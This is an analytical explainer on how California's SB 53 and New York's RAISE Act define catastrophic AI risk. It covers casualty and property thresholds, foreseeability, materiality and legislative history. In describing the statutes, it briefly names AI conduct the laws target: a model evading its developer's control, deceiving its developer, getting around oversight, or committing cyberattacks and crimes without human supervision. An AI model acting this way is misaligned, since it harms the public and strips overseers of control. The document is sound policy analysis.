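# How California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic AI risk

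## The two state laws and the definition they share

California and New York have each passed a law regulating the companies that train the largest general-purpose AI models. California's is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, and New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Both are mainly disclosure laws. A company must publish a document describing how it handles catastrophic risk, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state.

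California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define "catastrophic risk" the same way. To qualify, a risk must involve both a minimum amount of harm (death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage) and at least one of three kinds of model conduct. The definition doesn't depend on how generally intelligent the model is or whether it is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks.

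### Who has to comply

Both laws cover frontier models, which they define as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is one that learns from a broad data set, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. The count of operations includes any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer does later. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* points out that this extra training can put a model above the threshold even if the original run was below it.

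A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, but this excludes few models that anyone can use over the internet.

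### What they have to do

The central document is the frontier AI framework, which only large frontier developers must write. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, lists all ten topics it must cover. The company must describe its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk and needs more safeguards. It must also describe those safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, and its security for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The framework must also cover the risks of using the company's models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

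Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need to include only a website, a way to contact them, the release date, the model's languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A company that already includes all this in a system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a model's release, meets this requirement.

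Under both laws, large frontier developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the committee's analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, gives as the reason that the most serious risks may appear well before release, while transparency reports cover only released models. In California, a developer can set a different reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it.

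All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents. The four kinds include some cases of loss of control, in which a model acts outside the direction of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both laws require the company to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

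The two laws impose nearly identical duties, but their surrounding provisions differ. The New York entries follow the amended bill text in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE, as amended) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
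| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having grounds to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Whistleblower rules specific to frontier AI | Yes | No |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement at least every two years, plus a share of the office's costs |
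| Exemption for academic research | None | Accredited colleges and universities in the state |

Only the state attorney general can sue for these civil penalties, and in both states they apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue, for example, has to report a critical safety incident, but the penalty clause sets no fine for failing to do so. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

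### How the laws came about

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a much more demanding bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener, which the California legislature passed in 2024. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, and outside audits. It would also have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", the bill's term for the outcomes it was meant to prevent. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it applied only to the most expensive models, whatever their use, and could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also wrote that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

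Newsom then commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, which published its report in June 2025. The report recommended transparency and incident reporting, and advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. SB 53 partly follows that advice. Opponents also persuaded lawmakers to drop a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raise the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and lower the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk, which probably explains why a definition about casualties and property includes a list of things models do.

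Oddly, SB 53 kept the feature Newsom had complained about. Like the earlier bill, it covers only the models built with the most computing power, and it adds a revenue test. The two bills differ in the weight of their obligations. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need another law. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to the official text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

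New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the condition that lawmakers rewrite it in the new year. They introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one taken largely from California's law. It removed the original's ban on large developers deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, its requirement that they have a yearly independent audit, and penalties of up to $30 million.

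### Whether federal law overrides them

As of early December 2026, no federal statute displaces either law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts to override state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge such laws, and cut states with "onerous" ones off from some federal broadband money. In March 2026, a White House framework called for a single, minimally burdensome national standard. In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override some state AI laws, using Colorado's as the example. None of these is an act of Congress, and at the end of November it was still unclear whether a court would accept the government's theory.

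Congress is the more serious threat to the state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that included a three-year preemption clause, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal* by the policy group Future of Privacy Forum. In July they and four colleagues introduced a frontier-model bill that grew out of the same effort, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees and nothing after that. The bill would bar "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. SB 53 and RAISE consist mostly of obligations in two of those three areas, though the word "new" leaves room to argue about whether the bar would cover existing laws. Stan's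 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators have their own draft, which would also override state AI laws.

The politics may be changing, however. Democrats take over the House in January 2027, and in November Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which state laws stronger than the federal one would survive. In any case, California's law does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it. Regulators in both states can also accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if the rule is at least substantially equivalent to their own.

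### The definition, taken apart

The statutory definition is one long sentence followed by a list of exclusions. Its structure is easier to see as a formula:

**Catastrophic risk = Risk [ (K or P) and S and (W or U or V) ] and not E**

"Risk" here covers only a risk that is both foreseeable and material. It is the risk that a frontier developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will make a material contribution to the harm in the brackets. The letters stand for the following:

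- K: death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people.
- P: more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property, tangible or intangible. A fall in the value of shares does not count.
- S: the harm arises from a single incident.
- W: in that incident a frontier model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon.
- U: with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
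- V: the model evades the control of its developer or user.
- E: the risk comes from an excluded source. There are three: information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from somewhere other than a foundation model; lawful activity of the federal government; and harm from a model combined with other software, where the model did not materially contribute.

Either K or P meets the harm threshold, and any one of W, U and V counts as the listed conduct. The definition requires both the harm and the conduct, because the statute says the harm must arise from an incident "involving a frontier model doing any of the following", and only the three kinds of conduct come after those words.

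Two hypothetical cases show how the harm threshold and the list of conduct work together. Suppose a hospital group lets a frontier model set drug doses, and a bad update gives 60 patients a fatal overdose. The deaths exceed the harm threshold, but the model did not help with a weapon, attack a computer or escape anyone's control, and an unintentional dosing error is not murder. The risk of such an accident is therefore not a catastrophic risk under the definition. Now suppose a model running on its own cheats a shopper out of $40. This is theft by false pretense, which is listed conduct, but if nothing worse is foreseeable, the risk is not catastrophic because the harm is far below the $1 billion threshold.

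Some published summaries misstate the definition. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an otherwise useful explainer, presents it as four bullet points joined by "or", with the casualties and the billion dollars in one bullet and the kinds of conduct in the other three. On that reading, the overdose and the $40 fraud would both count, and the law would be much broader than it is. Wiley Rein makes a smaller error in its summary of the New York law, where evading control counts only when it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". That would define catastrophic risk in terms of itself. In the bill text, the phrase belongs to one of the four reportable incidents, the one about a model deceiving its developer.

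The square brackets in the formula enclose events that might happen, so a catastrophic risk can exist before a model has attacked anything or anyone has died. If a company finds in testing that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, it may already have a catastrophic risk, provided that mass casualties are a foreseeable and material prospect.

New York's amended definition has the same elements as California's, in the same order and nearly the same words. The differences are only copy edits, such as "fifty" for "50". The amended definition replaced the earlier term "critical harm", which had different numerical thresholds, so descriptions of the RAISE Act that use that term are out of date. These include much of what people wrote about the law in 2025, such as the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two states, which covered the bill then awaiting Hochul's signature.

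California enacted the definition twice. The second version, in the Labor Code's whistleblower rules, refers to foundation models instead of frontier models. An employee whose job includes managing these risks can therefore report a danger from a model below the 10^26-operation threshold, as long as the employer is a frontier developer.

### What turns on it

Nearly every duty in the two laws depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The statutes define a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk for the public and the state, and the ban on misleading statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and about the framework. Two of the four types of reportable incident also depend directly on the term. The exceptions are the basic transparency report, New York's disclosure statement,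 and the duty to report incidents in which stolen or altered model weights, or a loss of control, cause death or bodily injury.

Neither law therefore requires a company's framework to cover a danger that falls outside the definition, even if the company knows the danger is real and large. The hospital overdose is one example.

Neither law prohibits a company from releasing a model just because it poses a risk that meets the definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Under either law, a company could conclude that its new model poses a catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that conclusion, and release the model the same day, unless its own framework ruled that out. New York's law is slightly more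 demanding because the framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic, but it sets no maximum level of risk.

Both laws require a large frontier developer to follow the framework it writes for itself. Failing to do so can bring a penalty of up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. This gives companies some reason to promise little, but publication discourages weak frameworks because rivals, journalists and the company's own staff can see what it promises and whether it later promises less. The closest either law comes to a prohibition is New York's rule that a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, with a penalty of $1,000 a day.

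The definition could also be hard to revise, at least in California. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "catastrophic risk". New York's new office can make rules to implement the law, and its yearly reports, which begin in 2028, can recommend changes to any part of it.

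## The casualty and property thresholds

### Where the numbers came from

SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, set its casualty threshold at "mass casualties", a term it left undefined. In the text that AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, making or using a CBRN weapon was a critical harm if it resulted in mass casualties. Cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and crimes by a model acting with limited human oversight, counted if they caused either mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. The bill also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity", a catch-all that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has.

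Even the casualty test for cyberattacks and crimes was added late. The March 2024 draft had only the $500 million test for those two categories, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Under that draft, an attack that shut down a region's ambulances and killed 300 people would have had to qualify through the catch-all. By June, both categories also had a mass-casualty test, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

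The 2025 bills replaced "mass casualties" with a count of people.

| Draft | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, March 2024 | "Mass casualties" (CBRN weapons only) | At least $500 million of damage (cyberattacks and crimes only) |
| SB 1047, final text | "Mass casualties" (all three) | At least $500 million of damage (cyberattacks and crimes only) |
| RAISE, as first passed, June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion of "damages to rights in money or property" |
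| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property" |
| SB 53, as enacted, September 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| RAISE, as amended, March 2026 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |

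Lawmakers gave very little reason for any of these figures. The only explanation in the committee analyses comes from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written about the July draft, which notes that with so high a threshold "only the most dire situations are captured". This is a reason to set a high number, but it would support 100, 500 or 5,000 equally well.

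By September the casualty threshold had dropped from 100 to 50, which widened the bill. The later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists many changes that lawmakers made to satisfy opponents, nearly all of which narrowed the bill. It doesn't list or explain the lower casualty threshold, and the sentence about the most dire situations is gone. Supporters may have got the lower number in exchange for something else, but that is a guess. The analyses also don't explain why the dollar threshold doubled from SB 1047's $500 million to $1 billion.

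New York's casualty threshold of 50 is easier to explain because the state adopted it with the rest of California's text. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto RAISE or replace it entirely with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on the amended version.

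### Who counts as seriously injured

Under the statutory wording of the casualty threshold, a serious injury counts as much as a death, so an incident that kills nobody but seriously injures 51 people meets it. Both of the California committee's 2025 analyses open by wrongly describing the threshold as a number of deaths.

Neither law defines "serious injury", and definitions in other state laws differ considerably. California's workplace safety rules treat an injury as serious if it puts the worker in hospital for treatment, or involves an amputation, the loss of an eye or serious permanent disfigurement. New York's car insurance law uses the same term and includes any fracture. New York's criminal law has a stricter term, "serious physical injury", which requires a substantial risk of death or some lasting harm. If an explosion broke 60 people's arms and they all healed within two months,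 the injuries would meet the casualty threshold under the insurance definition but probably not under the criminal one.

The injury may not have to be physical. Elsewhere, SB 53 and RAISE use "serious physical injury" to set the 24-hour deadline for urgent incidents and "bodily injury" to describe loss-of-control incidents. Courts usually assume that a legislature intends different words to have different meanings, so a company could not safely assume that severe psychiatric harm is excluded.

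The ambiguity matters little for the disasters that companies mostly worry about, such as the release of a pandemic pathogen, because they would meet the threshold under any definition. It matters more after a smaller event, when 20 people are dead, 40 are in hospital, and the developer has to decide whether it has a reportable incident.

The laws set no limit on where the victims are or how long the harm takes to appear. If the rest of the definition is met, 51 victims in Brazil count, and the plain wording also covers 51 people who develop cancer a decade after a radiological release.

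### What counts as property

The enacted laws specify only that property can be tangible or intangible, which doesn't narrow the term much. Stolen money clearly counts, but it is harder to tell whether lost business, clean-up costs and stolen data do. These can make up most of the losses from a large cyberattack.

Lost business probably doesn't count toward the property threshold in general. A factory that stands idle for a week loses sales that it never owned, and insurers normally treat lost income separately from property damage. The wording of the 2025 drafts, "rights in money or property", might have covered more. There are two arguments for counting lost business, both stronger in California. California's Civil Code lists the goodwill of a business among the things a person can own, so a company that permanently lost its customers' trust might have lost property even if a week's missing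 sales were not property. SB 53 also requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, according to the enacted text in AGORA. The amended RAISE text from the New York State Legislature has no such requirement, so California courts could read the same words slightly more broadly than New York courts.

Clean-up costs are more likely to count, at least when they pay for restoring something to its previous condition. Repair cost is a standard measure of damage, and it would include rebuilding a wiped server or decontaminating a subway station. The costs of lawyers, public relations firms and credit monitoring for customers seem less likely to qualify.

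Stolen data is hard to classify as lost property because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Trade secrets are easier to classify because the US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that they can be property, and publishing one can destroy its value. A stolen chip design could therefore count for whatever it was worth. A hundred million stolen medical records fit less well, since the patients have mainly lost privacy. The weights of a frontier model are presumably intangible property too, and they could be worth more than $1 billion on their own.

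Both laws explicitly exclude one kind of loss, a fall in the value of equity. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the changes that addressed opponents' objections. The New York State Legislature's text of RAISE as first passed contains no similar exclusion.

Companies had a clear reason to want the exclusion. Without it, almost any embarrassing incident at a large listed company could have met the dollar threshold. A 0.05% fall in the share price of a company worth $2 trillion wipes out $1 billion. In January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in one day because a cheap Chinese AI model alarmed investors, even though nothing had been damaged.

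The exclusion is narrow, though. It covers a loss of value, so stolen shares should still count. It also covers only equity, not bonds, house prices or cryptocurrency. A court might infer that a fall in the value of these other assets can be "damage", since lawmakers apparently thought they needed a special rule to exclude falling share prices. If a model attacked a cryptocurrency's network and the coin lost half its value, the holders would have a decent argument that their loss counts.

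### The implied price of a life

Either half of the harm threshold is enough, so the definition implies an exchange rate of $20 million a person ($1 billion divided by 50 people). This can be compared with the value of a statistical life, which US agencies derive from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, preventing one death is worth $13.7 million to the group.

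The Department of Transportation also uses that figure, in 2024 dollars. Dividing $1 billion by it gives 73 deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency's long-standing figure is lower, $7.4 million in 2006 dollars or about $11.5 million after inflation, and gives 87. On either figure, the definition sets a lower bar for deaths than for property damage. For example, 51 deaths, valued at about $700 million using the Department of Transportation's figure, would meet the casualty threshold, while $700 million in damage would fall short of the property threshold.

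This looks accidental. The implied rate in the July 2025 draft was about $10 million a person, below the department's figure, and it doubled only because the casualty threshold was halved while the dollar threshold stayed the same. The result is still defensible, since many people would want a safety law to be stricter about deaths than about property damage.

The treatment of injuries is harder to defend on these terms. The Department of Transportation values an injury it classes as "serious" at 10.5% of a death, or about $1.4 million, so 51 of them come to $73 million. By that method, a $900 million fire is about twelve times as bad as an incident with 51 serious injuries, yet only the incident with the injuries meets the harm threshold.

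Casualties and property damage cannot be combined to reach a threshold. An incident that killed exactly 50 people and destroyed $900 million of property would meet neither threshold, even though its total cost would be nearly $1.6 billion with the deaths valued in dollars. A formula that converted all harm into dollars would avoid this, but companies would then have to assign a dollar value to each injury in their forecasts, and most legislators would probably not want to be associated with such a formula.

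The exchange rate between casualties and dollars will also change over time, because neither law adjusts the $1 billion for inflation. SB 1047 would have raised its dollar amounts every year in line with California's consumer price index. At 3% inflation, $1 billion will buy what $744 million buys today in ten years, and what $554 million buys today in twenty, so the property threshold will get easier to meet while the casualty threshold stays the same. The Department of Transportation's value of a life has grown by about 3.5% a year since 2012. If that continues, it will reach $20 million around 2035, and the two thresholds will then be equal by the department's measure.

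### The thresholds applied to past disasters

None of the events below involved a frontier model, so none could be an instance of catastrophic risk. They only show how large a disaster has to be to reach the thresholds.

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft that the FBI attributed to North Korea. The loss clearly meets the dollar threshold because the cryptocurrency was property, and measuring the loss doesn't require an estimate of lost sales.

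In June 2017 Russian military hackers released the NotPetya malware through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread around the world, permanently scrambling the computers it reached. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018) reports a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage. Its figures for six companies add up to about $2.3 billion, including $870 million for the drug maker Merck and $300 million for the shipping company Maersk.

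Much of that was lost business. Maersk's chairman said that the company had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Even at a generous $2,000 a machine, this comes to $98 million, or a third of Maersk's loss. But if only a third of the worldwide total was property damage, NotPetya caused more than $3 billion of it, which meets the threshold on almost any reading.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 might not meet the $1 billion property threshold. A faulty update from the security company crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's count, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. The insurer Parametrix put the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. If lost business counts as property damage, the outage exceeded the threshold more than five times over. But the computers were not destroyed, and in most cases someone had to restart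 each machine by hand and delete a file. If only repairs count, half an hour of IT work on each machine would have to cost about $118 for the total to exceed $1 billion, which is possible but far from obvious. The fall of about 11% in CrowdStrike's share price that day would not count toward the threshold.

The most revealing case for the casualty thresholds is the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, when members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent on five trains. More than 5,000 people went to hospital. *Ataxia* (2000), a study of chemical and biological terrorism by Amy Smithson and Leslie-Anne Levy, reported 12 deaths. Doctors classed 17 patients as critical, 37 as severe and 984 as moderate.

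The 1995 Tokyo subway sarin attack killed far fewer than 50 people. Adding the 54 critical and severe cases brings the total to between 54 and 68, depending on how many of the dead were among those patients and whether the count includes people who died of their injuries years later. That total meets the threshold in both enacted laws. It would have fallen short of the threshold of about 100 in the July 2025 draft of SB 53 and the first version of RAISE, unless some of the moderate cases counted as serious injuries.

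Industrial accidents can far exceed the casualty threshold. The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh confirmed 3,787 deaths from the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, about 75 times the threshold.

### How other thresholds compare

People who track disasters professionally usually use lower thresholds than the two states do, while scholars of global catastrophe use far higher ones.

| Who uses it | People | Money |
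|---|---|---|
| Property Claim Services, which numbers catastrophes for US insurers | None | $25 million in insured losses |
| Swiss Re, a reinsurer, in its *sigma* catalogue | 20 dead or missing, or 50 injured | A separate loss figure, updated for inflation |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), in its list of billion-dollar US disasters | None | $1 billion, adjusted for inflation |
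| SB 53 and RAISE | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) | Between 10,000 and 10 million deaths | Between $10 billion and $10 trillion |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar, John Halstead and colleagues, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (2016) | About a tenth of the world's population | None |

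Swiss Re's thresholds for casualties are close to the statutory ones. Insurers set low thresholds because they want to know when many claims will arrive at once, as can happen after a hailstorm. NOAA's list is the closest match on money and gives an idea of how common such losses are. It recorded 27 billion-dollar weather and climate disasters in the United States in 2024. NOAA includes lost business in its totals, so its threshold is somewhat lower than the states' if lost business doesn't count as property under their laws.

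Bostrom, a philosopher, and Ćirković, an astronomer, deliberately left the boundary of a global catastrophe vague. They wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not qualify, and that one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would. Even 10,000 deaths, which they considered too few, is 200 times the states' casualty threshold. Neither NotPetya nor Bhopal comes close to being a global catastrophe under their definition.

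"Catastrophic risk" in these two laws is much closer to what insurers mean by catastrophe than to what researchers mean by existential risk. A reader used to that research who sees a company report a catastrophic risk could easily imagine harm a hundred thousand times worse than the law requires.

### One category for an accident and for extinction

One objection to the 50-casualty threshold is that it puts a bad accident and human extinction in the same category. Lawmakers were aware of the risk of extinction from the start. In its 2024 analysis of SB 1047, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection twice quoted a warning by AI company employees about loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". Yet SB 1047 would also have applied to a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage, and neither it nor the laws that followed set a higher tier for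 worse harms.

The usual reply is that a low threshold includes every larger event, which is right as a matter of coverage. An event that kills everyone also kills more than 50 people, so a developer whose model could foreseeably cause such an event through any of the listed conduct has to address that risk in its framework.

A much higher threshold would also work badly. If it were 10 million deaths, a company could argue that no such event was foreseeable, and it would be hard to prove otherwise because nothing like it has happened. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, but under a threshold in the millions, an attack on the scale of Tokyo would not count as such harm, so regulators would learn about the danger only from a far larger disaster.

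The low threshold doesn't rank the risks that exceed it. Suppose a company finds a 1 in 100 chance that its model will contribute to an attack killing 60 people, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will contribute to the death of everyone alive. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 in the first case and about 800,000 in the second. If both risks are foreseeable and material, both count as catastrophic risks, and the company has the same duties for each. The maximum fine for lying about either is also the same.

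Both legislatures state in their findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". But findings impose no duties, and the closest operative text states only that a company's thresholds "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Some companies set severity levels in their own frameworks, but neither law requires them to.

The objection is therefore right about what companies have to disclose, though not about what the definition covers. Requiring companies to state roughly how many people each risk could kill, in bands of perhaps 50, 10,000 and 10 million, would answer most of it without changing the definition. California would probably need a new statute to do this. New York might not, because RAISE lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting and publication requirements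 that serve safety and transparency, and severity bands seem to fit that description.

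## Probability, causation and the single-incident rule

The harm threshold sets how severe an event must be. How likely the event must be depends on the phrase "foreseeable and material risk", how much the developer must have contributed to it depends on "materially contribute", and whether harm from several events adds up depends on "single incident". Neither law defines these phrases.

### How likely the harm must be

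The definition gives no minimum probability, so a company cannot tell from it whether a 5% chance of disaster counts, or a one-in-a-million chance. It also gives no period over which to measure the chance, which matters because a 1% risk each year comes to about 4.9% over five years. The definition refers to the risk from "a frontier model", so a company with ten models, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster, could argue that it has ten small risks to assess rather than one risk of about 1%.

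Courts have long used the word "foreseeable" in accident cases, and it covers less likely events than one might think. In the Supreme Court of California's *Bigbee v. Pacific Tel. & Tel. Co.* (1983), a drunk driver veered off a busy road and hit a phone booth 15 feet from the curb. The man inside saw the car coming but could not get the door open. The phone company argued that nobody could have foreseen such an accident, but the court left that question to a jury. It held that an event can be foreseeable if it is "likely enough in the setting of modern life" for a reasonably thoughtful person to take account of it, even if it is not more probable than not. The general character of the harm has to be foreseeable, but not the precise way it comes about. New York's highest court took a similar view in *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), where a driver had a seizure, crashed into a roadside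 work site and left a worker covered in boiling enamel.

The *Bigbee* court also held that someone else's negligent or criminal act is no defense if the risk of that act is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. Terrorists are a known hazard of models that can explain nerve agents, much as drunk drivers are on busy roads, so an AI company could not expect to escape the definition simply because another person committed the crime.

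Juries usually decide foreseeability, so the outcome of a particular case is hard to predict. *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), a law review article, cites a torts professor who suggested that a foreseeable act could just as well be called "strawberry shortcake", because the word is only a label for a standard that judges can adjust.

The word "foreseeable" probably excludes very little for frontier models. The large AI companies have published warnings about biological weapons and loss of control for years, so they could hardly claim afterward that these risks were unforeseeable. The word might exclude a disaster that surprised everyone. Developers must report harm from a catastrophic risk, but a risk that nobody could foresee doesn't meet the definition. Regulators would presumably most want to hear about surprising failures, but a developer would not have to report one unless it fell into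 another reportable category, such as a fatal loss of control.

"Material" is the more important word. Its best-known legal use is in securities law, where companies must not mislead investors about material facts. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a case about a company that had denied being in merger talks, the US Supreme Court held that whether a possible event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. On that approach, a tiny chance of an enormous harm can be material. But "material" can also just mean "not trivial", in which case a company could look at the probability alone. Neither statute settles which meaning applies.

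In practice the company decides first, by setting its own capability thresholds, and neither law requires these to match any particular probability. If the attorney general disagrees, they can sue, and a court would then decide what "material" means, perhaps years later. Even then, the good-faith exception would probably protect a company that had sensible reasons for calling a small risk immaterial.

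SB 53 gives no California agency express power to clarify the phrase by regulation. New York's Department of Financial Services has more authority to do so. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's rulemaking authority as broad. A rule that gave even one numerical example of a material risk would help.

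### Three risks compared

Suppose a developer assesses three risks. In each, the model engages in listed conduct, and people die but no one else is seriously injured. The expected number of deaths for each risk is its probability multiplied by its death toll.

| Risk | Expected deaths | Is it a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| A 1% chance of one incident that kills 60 people | 0.6 | Probably |
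| A 0.01% chance of one incident that kills 10 million people | 1,000 | Depends on the meaning of "material" |
| 100 separate incidents, all certain to happen, that kill 40 people each | 4,000 | No |

A 1% chance of 60 deaths probably qualifies as a catastrophic risk. The death toll is above 50, and a reasonably thoughtful person would take into account a 1% chance of killing that many people.

The 0.01% chance of 10 million deaths is harder to classify. If "material" refers to probability alone, a developer could dismiss a one in 10,000 chance as negligible. If a court weighed probability and magnitude together, as in *Basic*, the risk would clearly be material, since its expected death toll is more than 1,600 times that of the 60-death risk.

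Weighing probability and severity together seems the better reading. Accident law takes a similar approach. The partial dissent in *Bigbee* quotes an earlier California decision that weighs the "gravity and likelihood" of a danger against the usefulness of the conduct that creates it. Engineers also take small probabilities seriously. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses one in 10,000 a year as a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core, though core damage does not necessarily kill anyone.

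A company could still avoid the problem by estimating the probability at 0.001%. Nobody can measure the probability of an unprecedented event nearly that precisely, so an outsider would struggle to prove the estimate wrong.

The 100 incidents fall outside the definition because none of them alone kills more than 50 people. Yet they have the highest expected death toll of the three, and the deaths are certain. Under a threshold based on expected harm, which some researchers have proposed, these incidents would rank first and the 60-death risk last.

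This last case is somewhat artificial. Real disasters usually injure people as well as kill them, and an incident with 40 deaths exceeds the threshold if it also seriously injures 11 other people. Death tolls also vary. If they followed a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events) with an average of 40, about one incident in 20 would kill more than 50 people, and the chance that at least one of the 100 did so would be over 99%. A developer that foresaw such a series would therefore usually foresee a qualifying incident too. The single-incident rule excludes much more when the harm is spread across many small incidents, such as 4,000 with one death each.

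### What counts as a material contribution

The developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model must materially contribute to the harm. If thieves copy model weights from a company's badly protected server and use the model in a deadly attack, its storage of the model may have contributed to the deaths even if the company never released it.

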